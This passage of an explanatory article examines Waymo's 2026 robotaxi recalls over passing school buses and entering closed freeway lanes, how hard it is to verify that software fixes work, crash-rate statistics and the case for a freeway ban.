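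Waymo identified the fault in October and finished installing a fix in 3,067 vehicles on 17 November. The fix instructed them to stay stopped for a school bus even if they seemed to be in the way. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded a twentieth violation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 to determine whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times. The update may not have fixed the original fault, or the cars may have passed school buses for another reason.

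### Checking that a rare mistake is gone

There is no public evidence that RL, or a blind spot shared by the driver, simulator and critic, caused these failures. The cause field in the June recall report is blank. Wrong priorities can come from a badly designed reward, but also from imitation or a hand-written rule.

Waymo also noticed some of the problems quickly. It found the first known school-bus error through its own monitoring, and its safety committee met the day after the seven freeway entries in May. Establishing that the fixes had worked was harder.

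Even a sensible fix can be incomplete. Suppose a car's planning software gives a penalty of 8 for staying close behind a stopped lorry and 5 for driving between cones, so the car drives between the cones. Raising the cone penalty to 10 corrects that choice, but the car will still drive between the cones to avoid a hazard with a penalty of 12. If it doesn't recognise the cones as a closure, it won't apply the cone penalty. A very high penalty could also be dangerous, because the car might brake hard in fast traffic if it mistakes stray cones for a closure.

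Testing the fix on the road takes a long time. Suppose the old software wrongly entered one in every 10,000 lane closures it encountered. By the same calculation as for fatal crashes, it would take about 30,000 closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that the new software does better, and about 300,000 to show that it makes at most a tenth as many mistakes. If the fleet encounters 1,000 closures a night, the first test takes a month and the second takes ten months. The incidents that AutoSpies lists began more than three months after the cars returned to freeways.

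Those figures assume that each pass is an independent test, but cars with the same software will probably react alike to the same layout of cones. If one car handles a closure correctly, another 999 passes at that closure add little evidence about how the cars will handle others. A layout that confuses one car may also confuse several in a row.

Engineers can test many more layouts in a simulator, where they can recreate the closures from May and vary the cone spacing, lighting and traffic. But this doesn't test kinds of closure that neither the engineers nor the simulator produces.

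Records from outside the system would be a better check. Waymo could compare its cars' recorded positions with road agencies' lists of planned closures. This would reveal when a car had entered a closed lane, even if both driver and critic had treated the lane as open. The lists would omit unplanned closures and police traffic breaks, so Waymo would also need reports from police and road crews.

### Fewer crashes overall

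Despite these failures, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. According to Streetsblog USA, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes.

Waymo's own figures are for more serious crashes. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that in June 2026 the company claimed 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers. By November it claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injury, according to Potter. These figures count different kinds of crashes from the institute's 68%, so they don't conflict with it, but they need more caution because they come from the company.

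The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls, if the cars drive enough extra miles. For example, if the cars drive five times as far and the rate falls by 40%, the number of crashes triples. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

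The average can also improve while one danger gets worse. Suppose a fleet has ten serious crashes in 100 million miles, nine in ordinary traffic and one in a closed lane. Over the next 100 million miles, better driving reduces ordinary crashes to five, but crashes in closed lanes rise to two. The total falls to seven, although the risk to road workers has doubled.

Entering a closed lane affects the crash rate only if the car hits something. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn freeway incidents, but eleven incidents are too few to show that such entries are safe. If each had a 20% chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 9% chance that none of the eleven did.

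Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers at the same closed freeway lanes would show whether the cars make mistakes there more often. Even if they don't, a software fault still deserves attention because it can affect thousands of cars at once.

### What a freeway ban adds

A ban protects road workers immediately, before anyone knows whether the cause is poor recognition, wrong priorities or a badly designed reward. It also requires Waymo to show that its fix works before the cars return.

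The protection lasts only as long as the ban, so the evidence for lifting it is crucial. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents and again in May, and both times the problem returned after the company eased the restrictions.

The ban on driverless freeway trips also means that the outer loop gets no new examples of how the cars handle freeway closures on their own. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, but it argues that human supervision can hide situations that a driverless car would have to handle. This may be less of a problem for closed lanes, because if the software plans a path between the cones, the specialist can take over and the recorded plan is enough to show the mistake. In sepsis care, by contrast, nobody can tell from a recommended dose alone whether it would have saved the patient.

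A narrower restriction is sometimes enough. During the school-bus investigation, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied with a request to stop operating at certain times. Waymo could likewise keep its cars away from planned freeway closures and allow them on other stretches. But this wouldn't protect workers at an emergency closure or police slowing traffic.

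Keeping the cars off freeways leaves some risk, because some trips move to surface streets, where cars meet more pedestrians and junctions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that the ban could change the length and cost of trips. Whether the ban prevents injuries overall depends on how dangerous the replacement trips are, which the number of freeway incidents doesn't measure.
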